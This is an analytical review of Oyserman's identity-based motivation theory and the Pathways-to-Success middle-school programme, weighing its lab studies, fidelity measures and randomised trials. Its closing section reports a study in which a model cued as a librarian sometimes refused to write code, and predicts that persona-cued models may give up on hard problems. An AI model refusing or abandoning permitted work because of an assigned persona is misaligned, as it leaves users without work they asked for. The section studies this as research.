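Efthymiadou and colleagues surveyed 598 tenth graders once, in general and vocational schools in Greece. In both kinds of school, students who agreed more with difficulty-as-importance reported better study habits, such as making a schedule. Those who agreed more with difficulty-as-impossibility reported worse habits, and in general schools they also reported lower grades. But those grades were from ninth grade, so beliefs measured in tenth grade can't have caused them. It is at least as likely that poor grades led students to see difficulty as a sign of impossibility.

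### Cause of effort or record of confidence

Much of this evidence could simply reflect students' past successes and failures. In the Chinese study, students with better marks in the previous semester tended to have higher importance scores and lower impossibility scores at the first survey.

An experiment by Burbidge and Oyserman shows how failure could have this effect. They gave 551 undergraduates 16 anagrams to solve. Eight were the same for everyone, and the other eight were easy, moderately hard or unsolvable, depending on the group. Afterwards, students given the unsolvable anagrams agreed more with difficulty-as-impossibility than they had about two weeks earlier, and less with difficulty-as-importance. The other two groups did not change significantly. However, the changes did not differ significantly between the three groups on either scale (p = 0.104 and 0.058).

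The researchers also excluded 41 students who attempted none of the eight shared anagrams. If most of these students had been in the unsolvable group, the exclusion would have removed those who gave up most completely.

Even if the anagram result is real, it doesn't refute Oyserman's theory, which allows success and failure to change people's interpretations. The experiments with statements also give her a strong reply to the sceptic. Students were randomly assigned the word they read, so the groups should have been similar in ability and confidence. Those who read "impossible" got fewer puzzles right, even though most of them rejected the idea (89 per cent in the first experiment). Their scores can't have been lower merely because they already believed that difficulty meant impossibility.

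This reply shows that the statements may have had some effect, but not that they changed how students interpreted difficulty. The word "impossible" may have made students expect to fail. Smith and Oyserman cite Brehm and Self's older finding that people try harder as a task gets harder, but quickly stop once it seems impossible. Lower expectations could therefore reduce effort without changing what students think is "for people like me". Similarly, the word "important" may have made students care more about the test, regardless of its difficulty.

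Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group that rates statements about the importance of school without mentioning difficulty. They could also ask students how many puzzles they expect to solve, and give half of the students an easy test. Neither Smith and Oyserman nor Oyserman and colleagues included an easy version of their tasks, so they could not show that a reminder about difficulty helps only when the work is hard, as one would expect from the theory.

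The sceptic's explanation seems more convincing for difficulty-as-impossibility than for difficulty-as-importance. The impossibility scale overlaps with measures of confidence, and in China lower certainty came before higher impossibility scores but not the other way round. Difficulty-as-importance is harder to explain as confidence, because it is only weakly related to growth mindset and was associated with more schoolwork in the diary study. But the randomised evidence that it makes people work harder is mainly the 50 extra seconds spent on a reasoning test, in an experiment that combined it with a comparison with other students.

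Oyserman and colleagues also warn against assuming that an effect seen right after the statements will last. A few minutes of puzzles can't show whether a student will persist with algebra until June. A better test would randomly assign some students to hear the message about difficulty repeatedly over a term, and record all students' confidence at the start, how long they study and the marks they get.

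## What the school programme consists of

The school programme returns to the same few ideas repeatedly over many lessons, whereas most laboratory cues bring an idea to mind once. In the current version, Pathways-to-Success, eighth graders have twelve class periods, two a week for the first six weeks of the school year. They work out what they want to become, how school can lead to that, and how to interpret difficulty at school.

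### From pairs of university students to one teacher

University students, working in pairs after a week of training, led the nine after-school sessions of the original School-to-Jobs.

For the Detroit trial, Oyserman and colleagues split the sessions into class periods and held them twice a week during the hour for elective subjects, so nobody had to stay late. *Supporting Identity-Based Motivation* (Oyserman, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaders as African American adults from Detroit with degrees in subjects other than education. They had nearly 40 hours of training and worked in pairs with groups of about 12 students. They held eleven sessions in school and two in the evening or at the weekend for students and their parents. About 40 per cent of the students came to at least one of those two.

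Outside leaders are hard to keep because university students finish their semester and community members find other jobs, so a school that wanted the programme every year needed its own staff to run it. Horowitz, Sorensen and colleagues reported in *Teachers can do it* that Oyserman trained all eight eighth-grade teachers at two Chicago schools in the 2014–15 school year. Each taught the programme alone, usually to 25 to 31 students, during the advisory period, which is for guidance rather than a subject. The teachers and schools also helped choose the programme's new name.

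### The twelve sessions

In the first session, students pair up and interview each other about a skill that will help them get through the year. Each student then introduces their partner to the class by that skill, for example as someone who is well organised or who doesn't give up. By the end, the students have heard the whole class described as people who can do well at school. The session is meant to make that identity feel shared, so that working hard seems like something "we" do.

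Horowitz and colleagues publish the observer's checklist for the second session, which shows how a period runs. The teacher greets the students, says that the topic is adult images, and asks what they did last time and why. The students then walk around the room and each pick three to five photographs that fit the adult life they imagine, thinking about what each picture means to them and when it will come true. The photographs show homes, jobs, families, volunteers and voters, and the people in them match the school's ethnic mix. Back in the circle, each student explains one picture. The teacher writes the answers up in clusters and asks what they have in common. Students may name work, family, friends, community and lifestyle, and the teacher mentions only the themes they raise.

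In the third session, students draw or write about positive and negative forces, meaning people or things that show them what to do or what not to do. Elena might draw an aunt who went back to college and a cousin who left school at sixteen. The session is meant to teach students that everyone faces obstacles and that other people's lives show ways around them.

In the fourth and fifth sessions, students make timelines by listing what they expect to happen in their lives and putting it in order. They learn to tell forks, which are choices, from roadblocks, which are obstacles they didn't choose. Then they draw a final version with one fork, one roadblock and a way around it. Every timeline starts in the present, so it includes school. The sessions present school as part of the path to adulthood and setbacks as a normal part of that path.

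In the next three sessions, Elena turns the path into a plan. In the sixth, she maps out on a board who she expects to be next year, who she wants to avoid being, and what she is doing or could do about each. In the seventh, she connects these strategies to the adult she wants to become. In the eighth, she writes an action goal in the form "because… I will… when…". She might write, "Because I want to pass algebra and become a nurse, I will redo my missed problems when I get home on Tuesday." All three sessions support action-readiness by giving her something specific to do that fits the identity.

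The ninth and tenth sessions are about difficulty. Students first get puzzles that look impossible and solve them by breaking them into parts. They are meant to conclude that hard things can seem impossible and not worth their time, but that difficulty can also be a sign of importance. They then use the same approach on an everyday school problem, such as a failed test, asking which future self it affects, what the obstacle is and how to get round it.

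In the eleventh session, students guess what they need to do to finish high school and get into college, and then see the actual requirements. In the last session, they put the sessions in order, name each one, and say what they liked and what they would change.

Horowitz and colleagues labelled each of the eleven sessions in the first Chicago version with the components of the theory it serves. Nine involve dynamic construction, six action-readiness and six procedural-readiness, and eight have more than one label. A trial of the whole programme therefore can't show which component helped. Some sessions might also help for reasons that the rival theories would predict. For example, students learn in session eleven how many credits they need to graduate, which is useful to those who didn't know, whatever they think of themselves.

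The message about difficulty also seems to have changed. In the 2006 account of the Detroit sessions, the main message was that difficulties and failures are normal and don't mean that a goal isn't really yours. The researchers' theory included the idea that difficulty can show a task matters, but they said little about it when describing the sessions. That idea is now the stated lesson of the puzzle session. A student might accept that struggling with algebra is normal without concluding that algebra is important, so the randomised trial may have tested a somewhat different message from the one teachers now give.

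### Why the students do most of the talking

Every session follows the same order. Students recap the last session, the teacher links it to the new one, students say what they already know about the new terms, and then they do or make something. At the end, with the teacher's help, they sum up what the session was about.

The order reflects the laboratory finding that people may resist a message about difficulty when it is obviously meant to persuade them. Students are supposed to reach the conclusions themselves and hear their classmates do the same. The researchers also keep the activities easy, because a student who struggled to imagine her future might decide that future wasn't for her.

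At least one teacher apparently did not keep to this. Horowitz and colleagues open their paper with a graduation speech in which a student recalls that the teacher "always told" the class "that if it's difficult, it's important". They quote the speech as a sign that the programme was useful, and the student clearly remembered the message. But the teacher had stated it outright, and much more strongly than the programme's actual message, which is only that difficulty can be a sign of importance.

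### Teachers who train teachers

If only the researchers could train teachers, the programme would spread slowly. Oyserman, O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) describe in *Process matters* how they handed over the training during three school years in Chicago, with 28 teachers and 1,142 students in ten schools.

Oyserman led the two-day training in the first year. On the first day, the teachers went through the sessions as if they were students, and on the second they learned the theory and practised teaching. The sessions took six weeks at one school and twelve at the other, and during that time the teachers had a weekly call to discuss problems.

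After that year, the researchers asked the two teachers who had followed the programme most closely to train the next group, with Oyserman's support. The training grew to three days, which left a whole day for practice with feedback. Four teachers then trained the third group without her, and each ran a separate weekly call. Everyone asked to become a trainer agreed. The researchers also invited continuing teachers to repeat the training, but none did.

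The researchers used interviews and videos to revise the materials every year. They cut wordy passages from the manual, added boxes with teaching tips, replaced large sheets of paper with slides, and gave the timelines two sessions instead of one. They also wrote a manual for the trainers. Delivery improved after the first year, but the longer training and better materials were introduced together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

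### Scoring delivery from video and surveys

Fidelity is how closely the programme's delivery and what students take from it match its design. To measure it, the researchers recorded every session and surveyed students within about a week of the last one. They scored five factors as percentages and averaged them.

| Factor | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Dosage** | Share of the planned tasks that took place, and whether sessions ran on schedule | Video |
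| **Adherence** | Share of the manual's specific teacher actions that the teacher carried out (15 to 39 per session) | Video |
| **Responsiveness** | Whether students did what the session called for, such as sharing ideas, and how engaged they were | Video |
| **Quality** | How warm, clear and well organised the teaching was, and whether the main point came across as true | Video and survey |
| **Receipt** | How confident students are that they can use the skills, and how far they agree with the messages | Survey |

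Horowitz and colleagues compare the programme's fidelity with figures from Durlak and DuPre's 2008 review of other programmes. In that review, programmes delivered with less than 60 per cent fidelity rarely had their intended effects, and people other than researchers rarely achieved more than 80 per cent. In the first Chicago year, seven of the eight classrooms passed 60 per cent and the other reached 59. Over all three years, 97.5 per cent of classrooms reached 60 per cent, and median fidelity was about 76 per cent.

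An average can hide a serious weakness. A teacher who scores 95 for dosage, 90 for adherence, 65 for responsiveness, 55 for quality and 40 for receipt averages 69, well above the threshold, even though the students were bored and took little from the sessions. Averaging makes sense if a high score on one factor can partly make up for a low score on another, but students who don't take in the message have arguably not had the programme at all.

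Measuring receipt causes another problem, because students report in the survey whether they agree with the programme's messages about difficulty. In analyses of individual students, each student's own answers count towards her fidelity score. A confident student who already thought hard work was worthwhile will score higher even if the teacher did nothing unusual. The fidelity score is therefore partly a measure of the beliefs the programme is supposed to change.

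The video scores also involve judgement. Two trained observers who scored the same recordings agreed on 75 to 88 per cent of their ratings, depending on the factor. After correcting for chance, agreement was moderate for dosage, adherence and quality and better for responsiveness.

### Scoring a student's hopes and plans

The researchers also check whether students' ideas about the future have changed by asking what they expect to be next year, what they want to avoid being, and what, if anything, they are doing about each. They score the answers for plausibility, meaning how well the hopes and strategies together would work as a plan for doing well at school.

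In Detroit, trained coders gave each student a single score from 0, for no school-focused possible self, to 5, for at least four along with strategies. The average before the programme was about 2.3. The coders needed a lot of training, so Oyserman, Lai and colleagues broke the judgement into four questions that undergraduates could answer:

1. Does the student describe any school-focused possible identities, and if so, how many? If there are none, the coder gives 0 on every question.
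2. Does the student give at least three strategies for them?
3. Are at least two of the strategies specific and concrete?
4. Does at least one of them involve other people at school, such as teachers or classmates?

Suppose Elena writes that she expects to be passing ninth-grade algebra and to be a better big sister, and that she wants to avoid being held back. She does her maths homework before dinner, asks Ms Ortiz about the problems she got wrong, and tries harder. Passing algebra and avoiding being held back are school-focused identities, but being a better sister is not. Of her three strategies, the first two are concrete, and the second involves a teacher. Her score is 2, yes, yes and yes.

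A classmate with the same hopes writes that he works hard, stays focused and tries not to give up. He also has two identities and three strategies, but none of the strategies is concrete and none involves anyone else. His score is 2, yes, no and no. The coders see only what students write, so he may well study as much as Elena. The programme also gives students weeks of practice at writing this sort of answer, and the board in session six has almost the same parts as the survey. A higher score afterwards could therefore mean that a student has a better plan or that she has learned to describe one.

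### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, so the researchers trained a language model to do it. They used answers from 1,844 students, coded by three undergraduates, to train DeBERTa, a fairly small model that sorts text into categories. It matched the human codes 88.8 to 93.5 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and the researchers expect 85 to 91 per cent agreement on new answers.

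These high figures mean less if most students gave similar answers. Before the programme began, 97 per cent of students in Detroit described an expected self that involved school. If the share was similar among the students whose answers trained the model, always answering yes to the first question would have done at least as well as DeBERTa. The other questions are probably a better test, because fewer students describe concrete strategies.

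For each question, the model also gives a score from about −4 to 4 for its confidence that the answer is yes. The researchers analyse this score because it is more fine-grained than yes or no. But confidence isn't the same as plausibility, so a short, clearly worded answer that includes three strategies might score higher than a long, untidy one that includes six.

A second model, DistilBERT, turns each student's answer into 768 numbers, and a statistical method then learns which patterns in the numbers go with good grades. The resulting score correlated at 0.42 with eighth-grade marks. That is strong for a few lines of writing, but the researchers built the score to predict marks, so the correlation doesn't show that better plans lead to better marks. The score may also partly reflect how well students write. Oyserman and colleagues treat it as a measure of identity, and they cite earlier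 work that compared this kind of score with one based on students' other writing.

### Ten years in four states

Oyserman, Burbidge, Huang and Sorensen published the largest study of the programme's delivery in 2026. According to USC Dornsife's *Pathways to Success* (2026), they trained teachers at 122 schools in four states over ten years. Of these schools, 116 delivered the programme, to 8,456 students in all, and 92 had enough video for the researchers to score fidelity. Teachers delivering it for the first time averaged above the 60 per cent fidelity threshold, whether they trained in person or online.

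An earlier version of the study, *Teachers can do it with support*, covers 203 teachers in the 92 schools. Fidelity was higher when teachers consistently prepared with the manual and kept to the times it sets for each activity. It was also higher in more urban schools, schools with a better climate, and schools where more students were proficient at maths.

The researchers conclude that schools should support teachers permanently and that fidelity checks should continue after the first year. This seems sensible, but the study didn't randomly assign support. Teachers who prepare carefully may be more conscientious and might have taught the sessions well with less help. The findings about schools are more worrying, because the programme is aimed at children in poor neighbourhoods and delivery was closest to the design where students were already doing better at maths. The differences were not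 large enough to bring the average below the threshold.

The 24 schools that delivered the programme but lacked enough video are a bigger gap. If a school was too disorganised to record its lessons, it may also have had trouble teaching them, and the average for the other 92 would then be too favourable. The study also covers only teachers' first attempts, so it can't show whether they keep to the design in their third or fourth year.

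Scoring the videos is expensive because someone has to watch them, so the researchers are exploring whether artificial intelligence could do it. Checking whether a teacher asked for a recap may be fairly easy for software, but it would also have to rate qualities such as warmth and clarity, and two trained observers gave the same rating for quality only three-quarters of the time.

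## Whether the programme raises school results

Testing whether the programme works requires comparing students who took it with similar students who did not. There are published results on marks from two randomised trials. In Detroit, students in the programme got better marks than the comparison group. A larger trial of a digital version in Colorado found no significant difference. Three later studies in Chicago linked better delivery with better marks, but every student in them took the programme.

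The first study, of the original after-school sessions, did not assign students at random or measure their marks. According to a summary by Oyserman and colleagues, students in School-to-Jobs improved more over the year than students in other after-school programmes. They missed less school, teachers sent them out of class less often, and they felt more attached to school.

### The Detroit trial

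Oyserman and colleagues ran the Detroit trial in three middle schools where two-thirds of students received free or reduced-price lunches. In each homeroom, they randomly sent about half the students to the programme during the elective hour and the rest to their usual elective. They followed 264 eighth graders, 141 in the programme and 123 in the comparison group, to the end of ninth grade.

The researchers made an unusual effort to keep students in the study. Only 15 per cent of parents returned a consent form by post, so the researchers phoned or visited the others, and 94 per cent eventually signed. By the second year the students had spread across 80 schools, but the researchers still had at least some data on 96 per cent of them in all four semesters. Students who drop out of a school study are often the ones doing worst, so losing few of them makes the results more trustworthy. The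 teachers who rated students' behaviour did not know which group each student was in.

At the end of eighth grade, students assigned to the programme had core marks 0.23 points higher than the comparison group's (p = 0.021). Core marks are the average for maths, history, science and English, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The difference is about the same as raising one of the four subjects by a full letter grade. Students in the programme also passed a larger share of their subject tests (p = 0.017).

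The researchers compared the groups on 14 measures that spring. All 14 differences were in the direction they had predicted, and 8 were significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average. The measures overlap, since students who skip school also tend to get lower marks, so chance differences between the students in each group could have affected several measures at once. Even so, this is the best evidence that the programme can work.

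### Students who were assigned and students who came

Some students assigned to the programme never really took part, mostly because their schools suspended or expelled them in the first month. The researchers therefore analysed the results twice. One analysis, called intention to treat, includes all 264 students in their original groups, whether or not they attended. The other includes only the 116 students who attended at least five sessions and 112 comparison students who, according to a statistical model, would probably have done so too. The paper gives averages only for these 228 students.

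| Outcome | Programme (116) | Comparison (112) | p, these 228 students | p, all 264 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Core marks, eighth grade** | 1.98 | 1.83 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| **Share of subject tests passed, eighth grade** | 83% | 77% | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| **Unexcused absences in a semester, eighth grade** | 12.3 days | 14.5 days | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| **Repeating eighth grade** | 4.3% | 10.7% | 0.076 | 0.164 |
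| **Core marks, ninth grade** | 1.64 | 1.36 | 0.031 | 0.074 |
| **Weekly homework, ninth grade** | 2.5 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| **Unexcused absences in a semester, ninth grade** | 22.5 days | 24.8 days | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| **Depression score, ninth grade** | 10.4 | 12.3 | 0.049 | 0.187 |

The choice of sample matters little for the eighth-grade results but a good deal for the ninth-grade ones. Among the 228, the groups differed significantly on all six outcomes tested at the end of ninth grade, though every p-value lay between 0.027 and 0.049. Among all 264, they differed significantly only on homework. The gap in ninth-grade marks is 0.21 points in the full sample and 0.28 in the smaller one, so the programme may well have had a lasting effect, but the result is too uncertain to rule out chance.

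The smaller sample may also favour the programme. It leaves out 25 of the 141 programme students (18 per cent) but only 11 of the 123 comparison students (9 per cent). Because the researchers assigned students at random, a similar proportion of the comparison group, about 22 students, should have been non-attenders. If the model missed half of them, the comparison group kept some students who were likely to be suspended, while the programme group had lost similar students. This problem doesn't explain the estimated effect on eighth-grade marks, which was slightly larger in the full sample.

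Oyserman and colleagues also write that the gap in marks between the two groups grew over time. Marks fell in both groups between eighth and ninth grade, but less in the programme group. However, the test for a widening gap gave p = 0.055 among the 228 students and 0.27 among all 264.

The researchers gave a mark of 0 to any student who was not enrolled in a school that semester, and counted each day out of school as an absence. This is sensible because dropping out is one of the worst school results, but it lets a few students shift the averages. Five more dropouts among the 112 comparison students would lower that group's ninth-grade average by about 0.06 points, roughly a fifth of the gap between the groups.

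The researchers call the programme's effect on eighth-grade absences large (d = 0.73). The gap was the same in ninth grade, 2.25 days, but d was 0.30 because the two analyses divide by different measures of spread. The difference in days is easier to interpret. Students in the programme missed a little over two fewer days each semester, but still missed more than twelve.

### How much possible selves explain

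The detailed results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that changes in possible selves explain the programme's effects. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the programme's total effect on ninth-grade marks (0.090 standard deviations) among several routes. Routes through possible selves accounted for 0.036. The remaining 0.054, or 60 per cent, came through better attendance without any measured change in possible selves.

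The model can't show why attendance improved. Students in the programme met in small groups with adults who took an interest in their futures, and some may have come to school more because they enjoyed the sessions. But enjoyment can't be the whole explanation, because the sessions lasted only seven weeks and the gap in attendance was still there at the end of ninth grade. Students may have changed how they interpreted difficulty, but the researchers had no scale to measure this at the time, so the trial provides little evidence about the most distinctive part of Oyserman's theory.

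One result does fit the theory's claims about group identity. Among students in the programme, those who felt closer to their racial or ethnic group had more plausible plans for school in ninth grade. The comparison group showed no significant link between the two. This would be expected if the sessions had made school feel like something "we" do, but the difference in this link between programme and comparison students was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

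### A digital version in Colorado

A programme that students can use on their own would be much cheaper to spread than one that needs trained adults. The University of Southern California worked on such a version with the company Filament Games, the research organisation McREL, and South Central BOCES, an agency that serves Colorado school districts. McREL's *Using digital learning experiences to increase academic success*, a page for recruiting schools, describes a game that students would play in class for 15 to 20 minutes twice a week in autumn 2017, for a total of about three hours. The partners wanted rural and other non-urban schools where at least 40 per cent of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

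The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education service, checks the quality of research on schooling. Its *Evaluation Report* (2021) reviews a randomised trial of the game in ten Colorado schools. Students in the comparison group played a different educational game, either Motion Force in science lessons or Sleep Furiously in language arts. Teachers received no training or coaching and only had to give students time on the software.

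The trial found no significant effect on cumulative marks after six months (1,287 students) or 18 months (1,242 students). It also found no significant effect on engagement at six months, measured by students' ratings of themselves and teachers' ratings of their initiative and disruptive behaviour. The Clearinghouse gave the trial its highest rating, "without reservations", and classed the effects as indeterminate, meaning the evidence does not establish that the game helped or harmed.

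This result does not rule out a small benefit. If the researchers assigned students individually to two groups of about equal size, as the use of both games within the same kind of lesson suggests, they had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.16 standard deviations. They would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.25, the eighth-grade effect in Detroit. The trial was less sensitive if they assigned whole classes. Either way, a gain of 0.05 could easily have gone undetected, and even that might be worth having from a game that takes three hours and needs no training.

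### Better delivery and better marks in Chicago

The Chicago studies examine the teacher-led version. Horowitz and colleagues studied all 211 eighth graders in two schools and found that students who had the programme delivered more closely to its design had better marks in core subjects and were less likely to fail a course. Oyserman and colleagues reported similar findings in 2021 for 1,142 students in ten schools. The 2025 study followed 875 of those students into ninth grade.

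The three studies follow one growing group of students. The two schools in the first study were also the first two of the ten in the second. The 2025 paper describes the second study as having replicated the first, but a replication normally uses new participants. The second study added eight schools, but the third added only a year of follow-up.

None of the three had an untreated comparison group. If one class has a fidelity score of 65 and averages a C, while another scores 85 and averages a B, the sessions may have helped the second class more. But the second teacher may be warm, clear and well organised in every lesson, and these qualities raise the fidelity score. Her students may also be more engaged in everything they do. The teachers who ran the sessions also taught core subjects, sometimes to the same students, so some of the marks came from teachers whose delivery the researchers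 were scoring.

The researchers adjusted for seventh-grade results, which deals with some of this because it compares students who started from a similar point. The adjustment doesn't account for a good eighth-grade teacher, who would improve marks during the year with or without the programme. To separate the teacher's effect from the programme's, researchers would need classes with similar teachers and students but no sessions. Without them, the studies can't show whether the programme raised marks, or by how much.

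The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education, described the aims of this project more modestly. It lists among the key outcomes that teachers could train one another and deliver the programme as designed. It left testing whether the programme works to a separate grant.

The 2021 paper nevertheless estimates that raising fidelity from the 60 per cent threshold to 80 per cent would raise academic results by half a standard deviation. This is hard to believe. The estimate is about twice the effect on eighth-grade marks in Detroit, where the researchers compared the programme with no programme. Improving delivery from adequate to excellent should make less difference than introducing the programme. The estimate is also larger than any effect in a review of middle-school programmes that the paper cites, where effects ranged from −0.15 to 0.38.

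Their standardised estimate implies a smaller difference. They report that results differ by 0.109 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fidelity (the paper prints a minus sign but describes an improvement). Half the students had fidelity scores above 75 and a quarter above 80, so a standard deviation was probably about 7 points. A 20-point difference in fidelity would then correspond to a difference in results of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is still large for a comparison between two levels of delivery and probably reflects differences between teachers.

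The same method produced even larger estimates for other outcomes. An increase in fidelity from 60 to 80 per cent was associated with gains of 0.88 standard deviations in students' self-rated social and emotional skills and 0.68 in their self-rated investment in their goals. If better teaching of twelve class periods could change teenagers this much, the effect on marks should be easy to see in a randomised trial.

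### Two estimates of the effect of motivation

In the 2025 study, Oyserman and colleagues tested whether well-delivered sessions strengthen students' identity-based motivation, whether stronger motivation improves their eighth-grade results, and whether better eighth-grade results improve their ninth-grade results. They estimated a coefficient for each link in a single model. A coefficient of 0.5 means that students who are one standard deviation higher on the first measure are half a standard deviation higher on the second, when the other measures in the model are equal.

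The link from motivation to eighth-grade results was 0.07 and the link from there to ninth-grade results was 0.50. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect of motivation on ninth-grade results:

0.07 × 0.50 = 0.035, or about 0.04

If marks had a standard deviation of one grade point, a student one standard deviation more motivated would end ninth grade with an average 0.035 points higher. Raising one of four subjects by a letter adds 0.25 points, so this is like about one in seven such students getting one better letter grade. The researchers found no significant direct effect of motivation on ninth-grade results beyond this.

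That small figure is the effect of motivation, and the effect of better delivery must be smaller because delivery changes motivation only partly. If, for illustration, a one-standard-deviation increase in fidelity raised motivation by a quarter of a standard deviation, its effect on ninth-grade results would be 0.25 × 0.07 × 0.50, or about 0.009. With 875 students, researchers could not distinguish an effect that small from zero without assuming that this chain of effects is correct.

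The researchers then analysed the same students with a second model, in which the link from motivation to eighth-grade results was 0.44 instead of 0.07. If the link from eighth-grade to ninth-grade results were still 0.50, motivation's indirect effect on ninth-grade results would be 0.22, about six times the first estimate. In the first model, motivation barely helps predict eighth-grade results once seventh-grade results are known, while in the second it predicts them about as strongly as seventh-grade results do.

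The first model combines scores for students' possible selves, their strategies and the two interpretations of difficulty. The second treats motivation as a hidden factor behind three of the measures and estimates it from what they have in common. Oyserman and colleagues explain that the second approach corrects more for measurement error. Such corrections are reasonable in principle. An unreliable thermometer makes temperature look less closely related to illness than it is, and correcting for its errors strengthens the estimated relationship.

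They add that the coefficients are not directly comparable, that the true effect probably includes both possibilities, and that the results are robust because both models show significant links in the same direction. The models do agree on direction, but they differ seriously on the size of the effect. Based on the standard errors, the plausible range is about 0.03 to 0.12 for the first estimate and about 0.26 to 0.62 for the second, with no overlap. Measurement error may not explain all of this difference, because the first model also corrected for it.

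One reason to distrust the larger figure is that one of its three measures is a score the researchers designed to predict marks from students' writing about their futures. Students wrote these answers at the end of eighth grade, but the version of the score developed for this study correlated as closely with their seventh-grade marks (0.43) as with their eighth-grade marks. The score seems to partly reflect how well a student has already done.

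The other reason is that students answered the questions about motivation in late May or early June, when they already knew most of their eighth-grade marks. A student who has just had a good year is likely to describe himself as someone who does well at school, and adjusting for seventh-grade marks wouldn't remove that influence.

### Studies by other teams

Other researchers have used the programme, but apparently not to test its effect on school marks. Oyserman and colleagues report that Florea and Negru-Subtirica, working in Romania, replicated its effect on how students interpret difficulty. They also cite teams who found that it affected whether students could see themselves as future engineers or scientists. The Romanian work is the closest to an independent replication, and it is encouraging that the sessions can change these beliefs in another language and school system. But the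 questionnaire asks about the same interpretation of difficulty that the sessions teach, so students' agreement with it afterwards is weak evidence that their marks would improve.

### Why the Detroit and Colorado results differ

The Colorado game left out much of what should make the programme work according to the theory. The classroom sessions rely on classmates to make school feel like something "we" do, and a student playing a game alone gets little of that. If that is why the game failed, a teacher-led version could still succeed.

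The game also took at most half as long as the twelve classroom sessions, which last 30 to 45 minutes each and six to nine hours in total. Detroit students had trained leaders as well. But the difference in length is only a limited defence of the programme, because the researchers have presented its brevity as an advantage and the laboratory experiments behind it took a few minutes.

The comparison groups differed too. In Detroit, comparison students went to an ordinary elective, so some of the programme's benefit may have come from extra adult attention or from doing something new. In Colorado, both groups played a new game, so novelty would not have favoured either. The comparison group's games may have taught some science or language, but three hours of play seems unlikely to have raised a cumulative average much.

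The programme may help only some students. Nearly nine in ten of the Detroit students were African American or Latino, while 59 per cent of the Colorado students were White and not Latino. According to the theory, the sessions should matter most to students who suspect that doing well at school is not for people like them. This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the result was known. Researchers could check it among the roughly 370 Latino students in the Colorado trial, although with a group that size they could detect only a fairly large effect.

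Another explanation is that the Detroit trial overestimated the benefit. A trial with 264 students has little more than an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations, though adjusting for earlier marks improves the odds somewhat. Trials of this size that find significant effects tend to exaggerate them, for the same reason as the small laboratory experiments. The Detroit researchers could also choose among many outcomes and two samples, at a time when psychologists rarely preregistered their analyses. The true effect in Detroit was probably positive but smaller than the published figures.

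Both explanations may be correct. If the real effect of the classroom version is about 0.15 and the game's effect is a third of that, the Detroit study would still have had a fair chance of detecting an effect, and the Colorado study probably would not have detected one.

### Who evaluated the programme

Oyserman designed the programme and is an author of the after-school, Detroit and Chicago studies. In Chicago, staff of a separate organisation, the American Institutes for Research, collected the videos and interviewed the teachers, but two of them were authors of the first paper. Developers may get better results because they know how to train people and notice when sessions go wrong. But they also decide which sample to emphasise and which outcomes to report, and they have a reason to want a particular result.

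The Colorado trial had more outside scrutiny. Investing in Innovation, a federal fund for new ideas in education, paid for it. According to the National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance, grantees had to pay for independent evaluations, and the Institute of Education Sciences reports that a separate team then judged the quality of the evidence. Mark Lai, who wrote the Colorado evaluation, later worked in the same department as Oyserman and is an author of the 2025 Chicago paper, but that connection can hardly explain a result that disappointed the developers.

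The 2025 paper's section on earlier "rigorous" evaluations of the programme covers the after-school, Detroit and Chicago studies but omits the Colorado study, the largest randomised test of the programme's ideas with published results. The Colorado study tested a digital version, which is arguably different enough to belong elsewhere, but a school that read only the 2025 paper would not learn that the study had taken place.

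### The large Chicago trial

A trial of the teacher-led version could settle much of this, and the Department of Education has paid for one. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Pathways to Success in the Transition to High School* describes a $3.3 million grant to Oyserman in 2018 for a trial with about 5,040 eighth graders in 70 Chicago schools. The researchers planned to match schools in pairs and randomly choose one of each pair to start the programme, while the other carried on as usual and received the training later. They would compare all students in their original groups and follow them to the start of tenth grade, using school records of marks, test scores and absences.

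This design fixes most of the problems with the earlier Chicago studies. It has an untreated group, and because whole schools take part or wait, students in the comparison group can't pick up the ideas from classmates, as they might have in Detroit. Assigning whole schools makes the estimate less precise, because students in the same school tend to have similar results. If a tenth of the variation in marks lay between schools, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22, or a smaller one after adjusting for earlier marks. It still couldn't show whether any benefit came from the theory or from attention, since the waiting schools had no substitute activity.

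No results from the trial appear to have been published. The pandemic may explain part of the delay, because Chicago's schools were closed in spring 2020, when the first students would have finished eighth grade on the original timetable. The grant period ran until 31 August 2026. No results appear to have been published from a randomised trial of the teacher-led version in rural schools either. USC Dornsife warns that cuts in federal research funding will make it harder to learn whether the programme works in other settings, such as private and charter schools.

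## What the theory predicts for identity cues given to language models

If the theory applied to language models, researchers could test its central prediction far more easily than they can in schools, where a good trial of Oyserman's programme takes years. A developer can give a model an identity in one sentence and repeat the same test thousands of times. But Oyserman wrote about people, who have memories and notice that thinking feels hard, so it is unclear how much of the theory carries over.

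### Four predictions

If action-readiness carries over to models, a cue such as "You are a librarian" should change what the model does in ways the prompt doesn't state. An experiment in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) can show this. To control for the length of their other prompts, the researchers wrote a biography of Linnea, a research librarian, that doesn't mention code. They then asked two models playing her to write code. One of the models sometimes declined because she is a librarian, and that refusal comes from what the model associates with librarians.

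The theory also predicts omissions. The man who notices his grey hair may never think of colouring it. Likewise, a model playing a librarian might answer a question about falling sales with a reading list and leave out the short program that would find the cause. Researchers would notice the omission only if they compared the answer with one the same model gave without the cue.

Procedural readiness implies that identity should matter most on hard tasks. Suppose researchers tell a model that it is either a mathematician or a librarian and then give it maths problems. Both characters should finish the easy ones. On the hard ones, the librarian should give up more often, because she takes the difficulty as confirmation that maths is not for people like her. The strong form of the theory also predicts that the mathematician will persist longer than the same model with no cue.

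Dynamic construction implies that the same identity should mean different things in different settings, so the effect of an identity cue should change with the setting. For example, telling a model that it is a smart engineer might shorten its answers in a timed contest and lengthen them in a team chat, in each case compared with the same model without the cue. This comparison matters because the settings alone would lead most models to answer quickly in the contest and explain patiently in the chat.

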